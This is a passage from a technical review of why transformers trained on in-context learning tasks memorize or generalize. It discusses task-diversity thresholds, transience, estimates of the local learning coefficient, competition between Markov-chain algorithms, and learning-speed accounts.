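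The first direction mostly tracked the loss on the shared task. The second matched the difference between the memorizing predictor and ridge regression, although the analysis had not used either predictor. The predictions that contributed most to the second direction came from the third to fifth positions in a sequence. This makes sense because a memorizing predictor can identify the task after a few examples, while ridge regression still has too few examples to estimate eight numbers.

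Along these two directions, networks trained on few tasks moved straight toward memorizing. With more tasks, they first moved toward ridge regression, then turned back toward memorizing. Above the threshold, they reached ridge regression and stayed there.

Principal component analysis can produce curved paths with turning points even from a random walk, so the bends need independent support. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and trust the bends only because they coincide with the turning points in the loss on new tasks. The two directions also account for only 27.5% of the variation. The analysis therefore confirms that transience also affects behaviour on training tasks, but it can't show that ridge regression attracts the network.

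### Three predicted regimes

Carroll and colleagues explain these patterns by how the loss gap and the LLC gap change with $M$.

| Number of tasks | Memorizing solution compared with ridge regression | Predicted training |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Much lower loss, lower LLC | Straight to memorizing |
| Intermediate | Lower loss, higher LLC | Ridge regression first, then memorizing |
| High | Slightly lower loss, much higher LLC | Ridge regression until training ends |

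In the low regime, memorizing can be the simpler solution. With a single task, the network only has to multiply each input by one fixed vector and can ignore the examples, which is easier to implement than ridge regression. As the number of tasks grows, memorizing should become the more complex solution, and transience should begin at about that point.

Wurgaft and colleagues saw the same sequence of immediate memorization, transience and lasting generalization in their own problems. The sequence alone is weak evidence for the LLC explanation because other measures of complexity could produce it too, so Carroll and colleagues had to check that the LLC itself behaves as the explanation requires.

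### Estimating the LLC

Nobody can directly compute the volume of near-optimal weights in a space with millions of dimensions, so Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by perturbing the trained weights and measuring how much the loss rises.

The method samples weights $w$ near the trained weights $w^*$, with probability proportional to $e^{-bL(w)}$ times a factor that keeps them close to $w^*$. The estimate is

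$$\hat\lambda = b\left(\text{average of } L(w) - L(w^*)\right).$$

For one weight with a quadratic loss, the average rise in loss is $1/(2b)$, so $\hat\lambda = 1/2$. A redundant weight adds nothing to $\hat\lambda$ because moving it doesn't raise the loss. The theoretical choice is $b = N/\ln N$, where $N$ is the size of the data set. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) proves that, with this choice, the average of $N L(w)$ has the same leading terms as the free energy.

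Carroll and colleagues drew the samples by taking small gradient steps from the trained weights and adding random noise to each step. They did eight runs of 4,000 steps per network and discarded the first 2,500 steps of each run. They set $b$ to 30, so an average rise in loss of 2 would give an estimated LLC of 60.

Lau and colleagues found that the estimator was accurate in deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, where the true LLCs are known. The true values are unknown for transformers, so Urdshals and colleagues checked the estimator indirectly on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5. Models with a higher estimated LLC needed finer rounding, and the relation was close to linear over a range of training checkpoints ($R^2 = 0.98$). But they warn that the estimates depend on the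 sampling settings and probably differ from the true LLCs.

So a comparison between similar networks is more reliable than any single value. A comparison is enough for Carroll and colleagues' argument, which depends only on which solution has the higher LLC. But the uncertainty in individual values is a serious obstacle to calculating a switching time, which also depends on how far apart the two LLCs are.

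### The memorizing solution becomes more complex, then stops

The estimates agreed with the main prediction. Among networks that memorized, the LLC rose with $M$ and passed the ridge regression level at about the values of $M$ where transience begins. For large $M$, the LLC levelled off at that of the network trained on unlimited tasks. Three smaller transformers gave similar results. This agreement is the best evidence for the account, since the LLC could easily have stayed below the ridge regression level or started above it.

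But above 32 tasks, the memorizing networks' LLC stopped rising. Carroll and colleagues did not expect this, because memorizing more tasks should require more information in the weights. They suggest that the networks may have only partly approximated the memorizing predictor.

The flattening is a bigger problem for the timing. Between 32 and 128 tasks, the ideal memorizing predictor's fit advantage falls only from about 21 to 19 bits per sequence, by the same estimate used in the earlier description-length calculation. If the LLC gap stays constant, the formula predicts that the switch will come only a little more than a tenth later. The observed turning point moved from step 3,180 to step 14,700, 4.6 times as late. The turning point isn't exactly the point of equal odds, but that difference doesn't convincingly explain such a large mismatch. Either the estimates missed a rise in complexity,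 or something else delayed memorization.

The estimates could well have missed one. Some sampling runs had not settled, most clearly those for the finished networks trained on few tasks, which represent memorizing. A standard test also indicated that most runs were far from settled, but Carroll and colleagues set it aside as too sensitive because the averages usually drifted by less than 1%.

They also tracked the LLC during training. At the smaller intermediate values of $M$, it jumped near the turning point, as expected if a more complex solution was replacing ridge regression. At the larger intermediate values, the jump was weak or absent. The LLC also fell late in training at every $M$, including in the network with unlimited tasks. An earlier study of a similar transformer linked such a fall to many internal weights collapsing toward zero. The LLC of a finished ridge-like network may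 therefore differ from its LLC when memorizing was a competing solution.

### Does gradient descent follow the posterior?

Watanabe's formula describes a Bayesian learner, which considers all settings of the weights at once, whereas gradient descent changes a single setting a little at a time. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) compares the two in a network small enough to analyse exactly.

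The network compresses six inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Each input corresponds to an arrow in the plane, and in many of the solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. The five-cornered solution has a loss of 0.06874 and an LLC of 7, while the six-cornered solution has a lower loss, 0.04819, but a higher LLC, 8.5. The free-energy formula, with a correction for the prior, predicts a switch from five corners to six at 601 examples. When Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior, the switch occurred between 600 and 700 examples.

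Gradient descent also paused at polygons, and each drop in loss came with a rise in the estimated LLC. But Chen and colleagues never saw it go from five corners to six, even with 1,000 training examples, enough for the posterior to put more weight on six. They conclude that there is "no *necessary* relation" between the two kinds of transition. A barrier of high loss or a long distance can keep gradient descent from reaching a solution with higher posterior probability.

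They propose a weaker connection, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. It holds that whenever training moves from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same move at some amount of data. Most of the transitions they observed were consistent with this, and two were inconclusive. If the hypothesis is right, it supports the account of transience, because training does move from ridge regression to memorizing. It doesn't support an account of the threshold, because it allows the posterior to switch where training doesn't.

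Their experiment also separates the number of examples, $N$, from training time, which grow together in the regression runs. The data set stayed at 1,000 examples while gradient descent moved from one polygon to the next, so growth in $N$ can't have caused those moves. Training time seems to play a similar role to $N$, but the theory doesn't specify how many examples in the Bayesian analysis a training step corresponds to.

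Later work partly connects singular learning theory to gradient descent. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the theory is exact only for Bayesian learning, although other researchers have derived gradient descent as an approximation to a Bayesian update rule. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) derives a long-run distribution for gradient descent that resembles the Bayesian posterior but gives more weight to regions that training can easily reach. Applying this result to the threshold would require measuring how easily training can reach the memorizing solution from ridge regression.

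Turnbull and Simon question whether there are two solutions to choose between. In their theory, the network is learning the memorizing predictor all along, and a partly learned version of it happens to resemble ridge regression. Ridge regression would then be a stage on the way to a minimum and would not need a minimum of its own, although the free-energy comparison assumes it has one. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a measure of volume that could help because it also works far from a minimum, where it can count nearby weights that leave the network's outputs almost unchanged.

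### The terms the formula leaves out

The full expansion of the free energy includes a term in $\ln \ln N$ and a term that stays roughly constant as $N$ grows and depends on the prior, among other things. Carroll and colleagues assume that these terms cancel between the two solutions, but say that this assumption may fail, especially when $N$ is small.

Without the correction for the prior, the switch from five corners to six in Chen and colleagues' polygons would come at about 445 examples instead of 601. They calculate that another transition would come at 327 examples without the correction and 380 with it.

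For a list of tasks, the constant term also changes with $M$. If a model stores the list with one weight for each number, each task adds 4 to the LLC, half of its eight weights. In the standard set-up of Raventós and colleagues, the formula's leading term is then about 108 bits per task. But with $2^{14}$ tasks, each task generates a small share of the sequences, so the data support only the 76 bits per task calculated earlier. The leading term is about 40% too high, and the error depends on the length of the list.

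The leading terms also can't explain grokking, the reverse of transience. If both solutions fit the training data equally well and the general one has a lower LLC, training should favor it from the start. Carroll and colleagues note that the lower-order terms might account for such cases.

### Why the location remains unpredicted

Predicting a threshold would require the LLCs of the memorizing solution and of ridge regression at the same $M$. But the two ideal predictors are formulas with no weights to perturb, so their LLCs depend on how a particular transformer implements them. Carroll and colleagues could therefore measure each solution's LLC only in networks that had learned that solution. Just above the threshold, where the comparison matters most, they had no memorizing network to measure.

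The comparison they did make is also mismatched. They took the LLC of ridge regression from networks trained on many tasks, but the LLC depends on the data, so the same weights could have a different LLC on a list of 64 tasks.

A more direct experiment would be to train a transformer to imitate the memorizing predictor for 1,024 tasks and then estimate the LLC at those weights using the 1,024-task data. This would also show whether the architecture can implement that predictor.

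Even without those measurements, a rough calculation suggests that the formula can't predict the threshold by itself. An LLC is never more than half the number of weights, which is about 1.3 million for Carroll and colleagues' main network. With 362 tasks, the memorizing solution's fit advantage over ridge regression is about 17.6 bits per sequence, or 12.2 in natural-log units, if the errors are scored with the true noise variance. Even if the memorizing solution had the maximum LLC and ridge regression had an LLC of zero, the formula would favor memorizing after about 1.5 million sequences, or 1,500 of the 150,000 training steps. The actual network was still at ridge regression when training ended.

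The neglected terms would have to add roughly 1,000 bits per weight to make up the difference, which is implausible. More likely, the network can't implement the memorizing predictor well enough, or gradient descent doesn't follow the posterior.

The scale of the loss adds another unknown. Carroll and colleagues trained with Adam, a version of gradient descent that adjusts each step to the recent size of the gradients. Multiplying the loss by ten would hardly change how Adam trains the network, but it would make the Bayesian switch come more than ten times as early. Using the formula to make predictions about training steps would require a conversion factor between steps and evidence, like Wurgaft and colleagues' fitted $\gamma$.

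## What happens when more than two algorithms compete?

The accounts so far compare one way of memorizing with one way of generalizing, but some problems allow several ways of doing each. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on a problem with four candidate algorithms. The networks moved from one algorithm to another during training, and the task-diversity threshold was one of several boundaries between the algorithms.

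### Four algorithms from two choices

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current symbol. In a simple weather model, for example, rain might follow rain 70% of the time and follow sunshine 20% of the time. A chain's transition matrix lists these probabilities, with one row for each current symbol.

In Park and colleagues' experiments, each task is a Markov chain with 10 symbols. Each of the 10 rows in its transition matrix has 10 probabilities that add up to 1, so a chain has 90 free parameters. They drew $M$ chains at random, with $M$ from 4 to 2,048, and trained 2-layer transformers on 512-symbol sequences, each generated by one of the chains.

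A network can count how often each symbol has occurred, or how often each pair of adjacent symbols has occurred. Pair counts carry more information, but the network has to combine neighbouring positions to get them. It can use either kind of count to memorize or to generalize, which makes four algorithms. A memorizer works out which stored chains the sequence probably came from, while a generalizer turns the counts directly into probabilities. Park and colleagues call these methods "retrieval" and "inference". Wurgaft and colleagues' urn problem is a simplified version that needs only two predictors, because the order of the draws carries no information.

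If the current symbol is $a$, both memorizers give the next symbol $b$ the probability

$$P(b) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, T_i(a, b),$$

where $T_i(a,b)$ is the probability that $b$ follows $a$ in stored chain $i$, and $p_i$ is the weight on that chain. The pair memorizer sets the weights by multiplying each chain's probabilities for all the transitions in the sequence. The single-symbol memorizer ignores the order and multiplies each chain's long-run frequencies of the symbols instead.

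The generalizers don't use the stored chains:

$$P_{\text{single}}(b) = \frac{\text{count}(b)}{n}, \qquad P_{\text{pair}}(b) = \frac{\text{count}(ab) + 1}{\text{count}(a) + q}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of symbols so far, $q$ is the number of different symbols, and $\text{count}(a)$ leaves out the final $a$, which has no successor yet. Adding 1 to each pair count gives unseen transitions a nonzero probability.

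A two-symbol example shows how the predictions differ. Suppose a network has stored two equally common chains. One switches symbols 90% of the time, and the other repeats the current symbol 90% of the time. The sequence so far is A A B A B A A A.

| Algorithm | Calculation | Probability that B comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Single-symbol memorizer | Both chains produce A and B equally often, so each gets half the weight | 0.50 |
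| Pair memorizer | The transitions are 9 times as probable under the switching chain | 0.82 |
| Single-symbol generalizer | 2 of the 8 symbols are B | 0.25 |
| Pair generalizer | B followed A in 2 of 5 cases, so (2 + 1)/(5 + 2) | 0.43 |

If the sequence came from the switching chain, the true probability is 0.9 and the pair memorizer is closest. If it came from a new chain in which B follows A 40% of the time, the pair generalizer is closest and the pair memorizer is the worst of the four.

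### Where the boundaries fall

Park and colleagues used two tests to find out which algorithm a network resembled. In the first, they shuffled the context, which destroys the pair counts but leaves the single-symbol counts intact. If this made the predictions much worse, the network had been using pairs. In the second, they gave the network sequences from a new chain and compared the transition matrix it predicted with those of the $M$ training chains and of $M$ freshly drawn ones. A generalizing network should be equally close to both sets.

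The two tests divided the map of training steps and task diversity into four regions. With few chains, the networks ended up as pair memorizers. With more than about $2^6$ chains, they used single-symbol counts until about step 600, then switched abruptly to the pair generalizer. The number of chains hardly affected when they switched.

With roughly $2^5$ to $2^{10}$ chains, the pair memorizer slowly replaced the pair generalizer. With $2^{11}$ chains, the pair memorizer still hadn't noticeably appeared when training ended after about 108,000 steps. Park and colleagues also tested networks on the repeating sequence 0, 1, 2, which is very unlike the training chains. Accuracy rose to 100% when the pair generalizer took over, then fell to one third when the pair memorizer replaced it, because the network then used the most similar training chain to continue the sequence.

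The threshold of $2^6$ describes networks at their best on new chains. It would be higher for networks at the end of training, since transience removes the general solution from some of them. It also depends on the network and the data:

| Change to the standard set-up | Number of chains needed for the pair generalizer to appear |
|---|---|
| None (width 64) | $2^6$ |
| Width 256 | $2^{10}$ |
| Feed-forward layers 16 times narrower | $2^5$ |
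| Feed-forward layers 4 times wider | More than $2^6$ |
| Learned position codes | $2^8$ |
| 2 symbols instead of 10 | Almost never appears, even with $2^{11}$ |

Making the network four times wider gave it about 16 times as many weights, and the threshold also rose 16-fold. Raventós and colleagues saw much weaker effects in large regression networks, so the threshold may rise in proportion to the number of weights only while capacity is scarce.

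The comparison also depends on whether total computation or the number of training steps is held fixed. Park and colleagues gave every network the same total computation, so the wider one trained for far fewer steps. Because of transience, a shorter run should favour generalization, so it doesn't explain why the wider network memorized more, although wider networks also learn more per step. When they instead trained all sizes for 10,000 steps, the larger networks did better on new chains, which they attribute to this faster learning.

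Context length can also change which algorithm the network uses. In a network trained for a long time on $2^5$ chains, predictions on a new chain got worse with a little more context, then improved with much more. With short contexts, the network mostly acted as a pair memorizer. Extra symbols shifted its predictions toward one stored chain, but with 10 symbols the closest stored chain is usually a worse match for a new chain than the average of all the stored chains. With longer contexts, the network relied more on the single-symbol generalizer.

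### Fitting the network as a mixture

These regions have blurred edges, so Park and colleagues also fitted each network's output as a weighted average of the four algorithms. For each number of chains and each saved version of the network, they chose the weights that minimized

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Big\| f - \sum_{a=1}^{4} w_a f_a \Big\|^2\right], \qquad w_a \ge 0, \quad \sum_{a=1}^{4} w_a = 1,$$

where $f$ is the network's list of probabilities for the next symbol and $f_a$ is algorithm $a$'s list. The weights must be positive and add up to 1, so the algorithms can't cancel each other out.

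The fit is good but worst near the boundaries, where the algorithms are supposed to be mixing. The remaining error was usually about 0.001 and rose to about 0.005 there. If this is the squared error summed over the ten probabilities, each probability was typically off by about 0.01, or 0.02 near a boundary, compared with an average probability of 0.1.

Park and colleagues tested four arbitrary predictors, such as one that always predicted the same symbol. On their own, these didn't produce distinct regions, and when added to the four real algorithms, they got almost no weight. This makes it less likely that the regions are an artefact of the fitting method, though it doesn't rule out some other sensible algorithm. Two more memorizers also contributed little.

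Shifts in the weights can make performance on new chains worse while the training loss keeps falling. In the two-symbol example, moving all the weight from the pair generalizer to the pair memorizer changes the prediction from 0.43 to 0.82. This is closer to the right answer if the sequence came from the switching chain (0.9), but much further from it if the sequence came from the new chain (0.4).

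With $2^6$ chains, the weight moved from the single-symbol generalizer to the pair generalizer, then, after about 1,000 steps, slowly to the pair memorizer. The error on new chains therefore fell and then rose. With $2^3$ chains, the weight moved between algorithms in a different order, and the error on new chains rose, fell and rose again.

Park and colleagues fitted the weights using only sequences from the training chains, then used them to predict the error on new chains. The predicted curves had the right shape, which is good evidence for the mixture because the memorizers and generalizers differ most on new chains. However, the networks always did slightly better than predicted. Park and colleagues suggest that the pair generalizer may still be present and that familiar sequences trigger the pair memorizer more strongly. The weights would then depend on the context, as the context-length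 experiments also suggest, but both this fit and the two-predictor model keep them fixed.

Park and colleagues found some evidence of memorization inside the networks by searching the last feed-forward layer for neurons whose outputs matched rows of the training chains. With 4 chains, the average mismatch was 0.09 for rows from training and 0.17 for rows from unseen chains. With 64 chains the figures were 0.11 and 0.13, and with 2,048 they were nearly equal, at 0.17 and 0.18. This evidence is only correlational, since nobody removed the neurons to see whether memorization stopped.

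### Could a posterior predict the boundaries?

The fitted weights describe a network after training. Each condition has its own weights, so they can't predict how many chains another network would need to generalize. A posterior over the four algorithms could supply that prediction. Extending the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues from two hypotheses to four gives

$$w_a \propto \exp\left(-\gamma N^{1-\alpha} L_a(M) - \ln 2\; K_a^{\beta}\right),$$

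where $N$ is the number of training steps and $L_a$ and $K_a$ are the loss and complexity of algorithm $a$. Three fitted numbers would then cover the whole map, instead of three free weights at every point on it. A boundary would fall wherever the two largest weights are equal.

Nobody has reported fitting this version to the Markov-chain networks, but some of its predictions don't require a fit. The two generalizers don't store the training chains, so their complexities don't depend on $M$, and on average neither do their losses. The formula therefore predicts that the switch between them comes at about the same step for any number of chains, which matches what Park and colleagues found.

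The sharpness of the transitions is harder to match. As in the two-predictor model, a larger complexity penalty makes a switch sharper. The networks switched abruptly from single-symbol to pair generalizing but gradually from generalizing to memorizing, so learning to count pairs must carry a larger penalty than memorizing. But if file size measures complexity, memorizing would carry the larger penalty, because counting pairs takes only a few more lines of code, while storing 64 chains takes 5,760 numbers.

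File size also can't explain why the networks use the single-symbol memorizer for part of training when there are few chains. It stores the same chains as the pair memorizer but fits the data less well, so its posterior probability would hardly ever be higher. The networks probably use it because single symbols are easier for a transformer to count than pairs. When Park and colleagues changed the input so that each token already encoded the latest transition, the single-symbol memorizing phase disappeared.

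Another possible route is to calculate how much data each algorithm needs. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, did this for the urn problem, without fitted parameters. With $M$ urns, $q$ colours and $N$ training sequences of $T$ draws, an ideal learner that has to estimate the urns has an excess loss of about

$$\frac{M(q-1)}{2NT},$$

or half the number of free parameters divided by the number of draws. Memorizing therefore needs more data as $M$ grows. The generalizing predictor's rule has at most about $q^2$ parameters however many urns there are, so with enough urns a network can learn it first. Trained transformers matched both predictions.

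Cagnetta and Christensen say their approach could extend to Markov chains, but it may not explain when memorization replaces the pair generalizer there. In Park and colleagues' experiments with 64 chains, one training step contains 65,536 symbols, more than ten times the number of free parameters, yet this happened only after more than 1,000 steps. The urn theory describes how large a fixed training set has to be, but Park and colleagues generated new sequences at every step, so a lack of data probably didn't delay memorization.

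### Two thresholds with different causes

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* repeats the Markov-chain experiment with sequences of 256 symbols and up to a million training steps. It uses Bayesian versions of the same four algorithms and calculates how well each could do with unlimited memory.

As the number of chains grows, only the single-symbol memorizer gets much worse, because more of the stored chains have similar symbol frequencies. Its loss starts below the pair generalizer's and ends above it. The pair memorizer has the lowest loss throughout.

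With 128 chains, the pair memorizer comes close to its best possible loss after about 100 symbols, while the single-symbol memorizer needs about 1,000. The pair generalizer catches up with the pair memorizer only after about 10,000. This delay makes sense because the pair generalizer has to estimate 90 numbers, whereas identifying one of 128 chains takes only 7 bits. By the same half-a-parameter rule as in the urn problem, the pair generalizer's excess loss is about $45/n$ natural-log units after $n$ symbols, or 0.045 after 1,000. Longer sequences also let it overtake the single-symbol memorizer.

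The paper concludes that early in training the network takes whichever of these two algorithms develops first, although the crossover in $M$ suggests that the threshold arises because the network takes whichever fits better. It defines the threshold as the number of chains above which a network forms the pair-generalizing circuit at some time in training, and finds it at about 94, close to Park and colleagues' value of 64.

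To test the explanation, the experimenters slowed learning in the part of the first layer that attends to the previous symbol, which the pair generalizer needs. They cut that part's gradients to a tenth and trained for ten times as long to compensate. The threshold roughly doubled, although the architecture and data were the same. Telling the network which chain produced each sequence, which speeds up memorization, raised the threshold about tenfold.

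The slowed-learning result is a serious problem for the posterior. Smaller gradients don't change the loss or the complexity of any of the four algorithms, so with fixed $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ the boundary should have stayed where it was. The experiment that reveals the chain is less decisive, because it also makes memorization easier.

In 64 runs close to this threshold, all with 94 chains and differing only in their random starting points, some networks formed the pair-generalizing circuit early and the others never did within 50,000 steps. This split fits a posterior over weight settings better than it fits an average of the algorithms' predictions, because the networks didn't settle on an even mixture.

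*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* also estimates a higher threshold, at about 7,000 chains, above which a network would never go back to memorizing. Generalization is temporary between the two thresholds. The estimate comes from extrapolating the delay before memorization, which grows with $M$ roughly as $1/(7{,}000 - M)^2$. Extrapolating the falling share of memorized chains linearly to zero gives a similar figure, about 5,000.

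The paper attributes the higher threshold to capacity. In the memorizing circuit, the first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring symbols, and the second layer's attention averages these codes into a single vector that identifies the chain. The last feed-forward layer converts this vector and the current symbol into probabilities. When the experimenters replaced one sequence's vector with another's, the network predicted using the other sequence's chain, so the vector carries the memorized identity.

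They then built a smaller model with only these parts. Its threshold rose roughly exponentially with vector length, up to about 100 numbers. Removing a layer from the part that reads the vector cut the threshold tenfold, while adding a layer to the part that writes it made little difference. The main difficulty therefore seems to be converting the chain's identity into the right probabilities, rather than identifying the chain. This agrees with Park and colleagues' finding that narrower feed-forward layers make generalization possible with fewer chains.

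## Could learning speed decide the winner instead of complexity?

When experimenters slowed learning in one part of the Markov-chain networks, the threshold moved, even though no solution had become more complex or fitted the data any worse. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) had already proposed that learning speed sets the threshold. In this account, one part of the network memorizes while another learns the general method, and the network generalizes only if the general part forms before memorization is complete. Memorizing takes longer with more tasks, but learning the general method does not, so with enough tasks the general method forms first.

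### Remembering a label or copying it

Nguyen and Reddy built a list of $M$ items, each a random vector of 63 numbers with a fixed, randomly assigned label of +1 or −1. Each training sequence shows $k = 100$ items with their labels, then repeats one of them without its label, which the network has to predict. The network can remember the label from earlier training or copy it from the context. They tested copying with new items and memorization with training items that didn't appear in the context.

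Their transformer has one attention layer, which can compare the last item with the others, followed by a three-layer feed-forward network. It memorized the labels and never learned to copy when there were far fewer than 10,000 items, and it copied without memorizing when there were far more.

In this problem, unlike in regression, copying is as accurate as memorizing. Either can bring the training loss close to zero, so memorizing fits the training data almost no better than copying.

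### A model with two separate parts

To find out what sets the threshold, Nguyen and Reddy replaced the transformer with a simpler model. Its feed-forward part sees only the last item and can memorize labels. Its attention part can only copy. The model adds the scores from the two parts to get its prediction. The attention part's score is

$$z = b \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i\, \ell_i, \qquad p_i \propto e^{a\, x_i^\top x},$$

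where $x$ is the last item, and $x_i$ and $\ell_i$ are the context items and their labels. The number $a$ controls how strongly attention favours items that resemble the last one, and $b$ controls how much the resulting average of labels counts.

The model only has to increase $a$ and $b$ to copy. But the matching item gets only 1% of the attention at $a = 0$, compared with about 60% at $a = 5$ and 99.6% at $a = 10$. The useful signal is therefore weak at first, and the model makes little progress for a long time before it abruptly learns to copy.

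Let $r(t)$ be the average probability that the memorizing part gives to the wrong label at time $t$. It starts at 1/2 and falls toward 0 as the model memorizes. Early in training, gradient descent changes the two numbers at the rates

$$\frac{db}{dt} \approx \frac{r}{k}\, e^{a}, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} \approx \frac{r}{k}\, b\, e^{a}.$$

Both rates are proportional to $r$, because the attention part can learn only from errors that the memorizing part still makes. Until the model can copy, this is the only interaction between the two parts, so the memorizing part learns as if the attention part weren't there.

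If $b$ starts at 0 and $a$ at $a_0$, dividing one equation by the other gives $b^2/2 = a - a_0$. Substituting this into the second equation and integrating gives the time $t$ at which $a$ shoots up and copying appears:

$$2\int_0^{t} r(t')\,dt' = \sqrt{2\pi}\; k\, e^{-a_0}.$$

The left side works like a clock that slows down as the model memorizes. It starts at normal speed, since $2r = 1$, and stops when memorization is complete. The right side is the reading at which copying appears, about 251 units for $k = 100$ and $a_0 = 0$. If the clock stops before then, the model never learns to copy. (A unit of time here is some fixed number of training steps, which the theory doesn't specify.)

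### Solving for the threshold

The threshold is the list size at which memorization takes just long enough for the network to learn to generalize instead. Nguyen and Reddy measured memorization time by training feed-forward networks on their own, using lists of between 500 and 50,000 items. It grew as $M^{\nu}$ with $\nu \approx 0.7$, so doubling the list makes memorization take about 62% longer. They know of no theory that predicts this exponent.

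Setting the final reading equal to the one needed for copying gives

$$M^* \propto \left(k\, e^{-a_0}\right)^{1/\nu} \approx k^{1.43}\, e^{-1.43\,a_0}.$$

Suppose the threshold is 10,000 items at $k = 100$. With 200 items in the context, copying takes twice as long to learn, so memorizing must also take twice as long at the new threshold. This requires $2^{1.43} \approx 2.7$ times as many items, or about 27,000. Lowering the starting value of $a$ by 0.1 makes copying take 11% longer to learn, which raises the original threshold by 15%, to about 11,500.

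Nguyen and Reddy then trained the original transformer with different context lengths and list sizes. Its threshold grew as $k^{1.41}$, close to the predicted 1.43. This is impressive because the prediction uses an exponent measured in networks that had no attention layer and were given no context. But the theory predicts only the ratios between thresholds, so it needs one measured threshold to predict the others.

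The same measurements are evidence against a capacity limit. If the network lacked room for the list, $r$ would never fall to zero and the clock would never stop. But for every list tested, the errors fell quickly enough for the clock's final reading to be finite. The feed-forward network could memorize up to about 10,000 items almost perfectly, so the transformer had enough room at its threshold but learned to copy first.

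Nguyen and Reddy don't rule out capacity limits in other networks. Learning speed and capacity are also hard to separate by changing a network's size. For example, wider regression networks could have higher thresholds because they memorize faster or because they have more capacity.

### Why some networks generalize late or never

The time needed to learn to copy depends exponentially on $a_0$, so small differences in the random starting weights can cause long delays. To test this, Nguyen and Reddy trained at least 130 networks for each context length, drawing new items at every step to make memorization impossible. Most learned to copy fairly early, but some took much longer. The median time grew in proportion to the context length, as the theory predicts.

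Near the threshold, the theory predicts that networks either copy early or never copy. Suppose $r$ decays exponentially. If the clock's final reading is twice what copying requires, copying takes 1.4 times as long to appear as it would without memorization. This factor rises to 2.6 if the final reading is 10% above the requirement, and to 4.7 if it is 1% above. Longer finite delays therefore occur only when the margin is below 1%, and with no margin copying never appears.

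The results agreed. About 250 networks with different random seeds trained at $M = 9{,}666$ for up to 450,000 steps. Most either learned to copy early in training or didn't learn to copy at all.

### How regularization could cause transience

Copying, once learned, slows memorization in turn, because it leaves few errors for the memorizing part to correct. But it doesn't stop it. In the simplified model, the loss at this stage is approximately

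$$c\, e^{-b} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\, b^2,$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay on $b$. The number $c$ measures how much the memorizing part still has to learn. It starts near 1 and falls as the part improves.

Without weight decay, $b$ keeps growing and copying is permanent. Weight decay makes $b$ settle where $b\,e^{b} = c/\lambda$. For $\lambda = 0.001$ and $c = 1$, $b \approx 5.2$, which makes memorization nearly 200 times slower. As the model gradually memorizes the list, $c$ falls and so does $b$, to about 3.4 at $c = 0.1$ and about 1 at $c = 0.003$. By then, weight decay has largely removed copying, because memorization has made it redundant.

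The full transformer also lost the ability to copy, provided that weight decay was stronger in its attention layer than in the feed-forward network. While this happened, its losses on the two tests followed a relation that Nguyen and Reddy had derived from the simplified model:

$$L_{\text{memory test}} \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln L_{\text{copying test}}.$$

For example, a loss of 0.01 on new items goes with a loss of about 2.3 on the memory test. In that test the context doesn't contain the item, so attention copies the label of another item, and that label is wrong half the time. The match supports the assumption that the two parts add their scores.

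This explanation of transience doesn't apply to regression, though. Carroll and colleagues saw transience in regression networks trained without weight decay. Memorizing fits the data better there, which can favor a switch from the general solution even if nothing penalizes it.

### Which strategy is more accurate for each class?

Copying can also lose because it is less accurate. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, studied a model that chooses between memory and context separately for each input:

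$$f = \alpha\, g + (1 - \alpha)\, h.$$

Here $g$ is a memorizing predictor that sees only the item to label, $h$ averages the context labels, favouring those of items similar to it, and $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. The paper proves that a simple gradient-based method learns to give most of the weight to whichever predictor is more accurate on that input.

Memory improves each time an item appears, while irrelevant labels in the context limit how accurate $h$ can become. In one of their examples, there are ten classes and eight context labels, and an item's own label is 99.9% reliable. If one context label is irrelevant, the loss of $h$ can't fall below about 0.028. After $n$ appearances, the loss of $g$ is at most about

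$$0.010 + \frac{4.5 \ln n}{n},$$

apart from smaller terms. Memory should therefore win after 1,900 appearances at the latest.

Common classes reach that number sooner. In Chan and colleagues' synthetic experiments, five common classes made up 90% of the examples and five rare ones the rest, so each common class appeared nine times as often as each rare one. As the training set grew, two-layer transformers stopped using the context for common classes first. For a while, a network could memorize the common classes and still use the context for the rare ones. With 95 rare classes instead of five, networks kept using the context up to larger training set sizes. When the items were very noisy, memorization stayed inaccurate and networks kept using the context throughout.

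Every network in these experiments trained for 50,000 steps, whatever the size of its training set, so the change came from having more distinct examples rather than from longer training.

They also fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a Google language model with 1.8 billion weights, on eight questions about where people live. They then gave it prompts that placed the same people in other cities. The original model always answered with the city in the prompt, but the fine-tuned one sometimes gave the memorized city. This shows that a real language model can answer from memory even when the context contradicts it, although they didn't vary task diversity or look for a threshold.

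Chan and colleagues' account is closer to a complexity tradeoff than to Nguyen and Reddy's race. The 4.5 in the formula is half of nine, the number of free parameters needed to store the label probabilities for ten classes. Multiplied by $\ln n$, it gives the same kind of penalty as the free-energy formula, applied to one input at a time. Chan and colleagues point out that their theory doesn't cover cases where both strategies can become equally accurate. Nguyen and Reddy's copying problem is such a case, and learning speed could decide which strategy wins there.

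### When the two strategies share parts

Nguyen and Reddy's calculation relies on two separate parts. But *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) found much less separation in transformers with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. The networks had to label images of handwritten characters from 12,800 classes. Each context held two labelled images, one from the same class as the image to label.

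The networks first learned to copy the label of the matching image, then switched to a mixed strategy. The final network had memorized which label belonged to each character, and it copied that label from the context regardless of which image the label stood next to. When Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels, the network therefore still output the memorized label, which was wrong according to the context.

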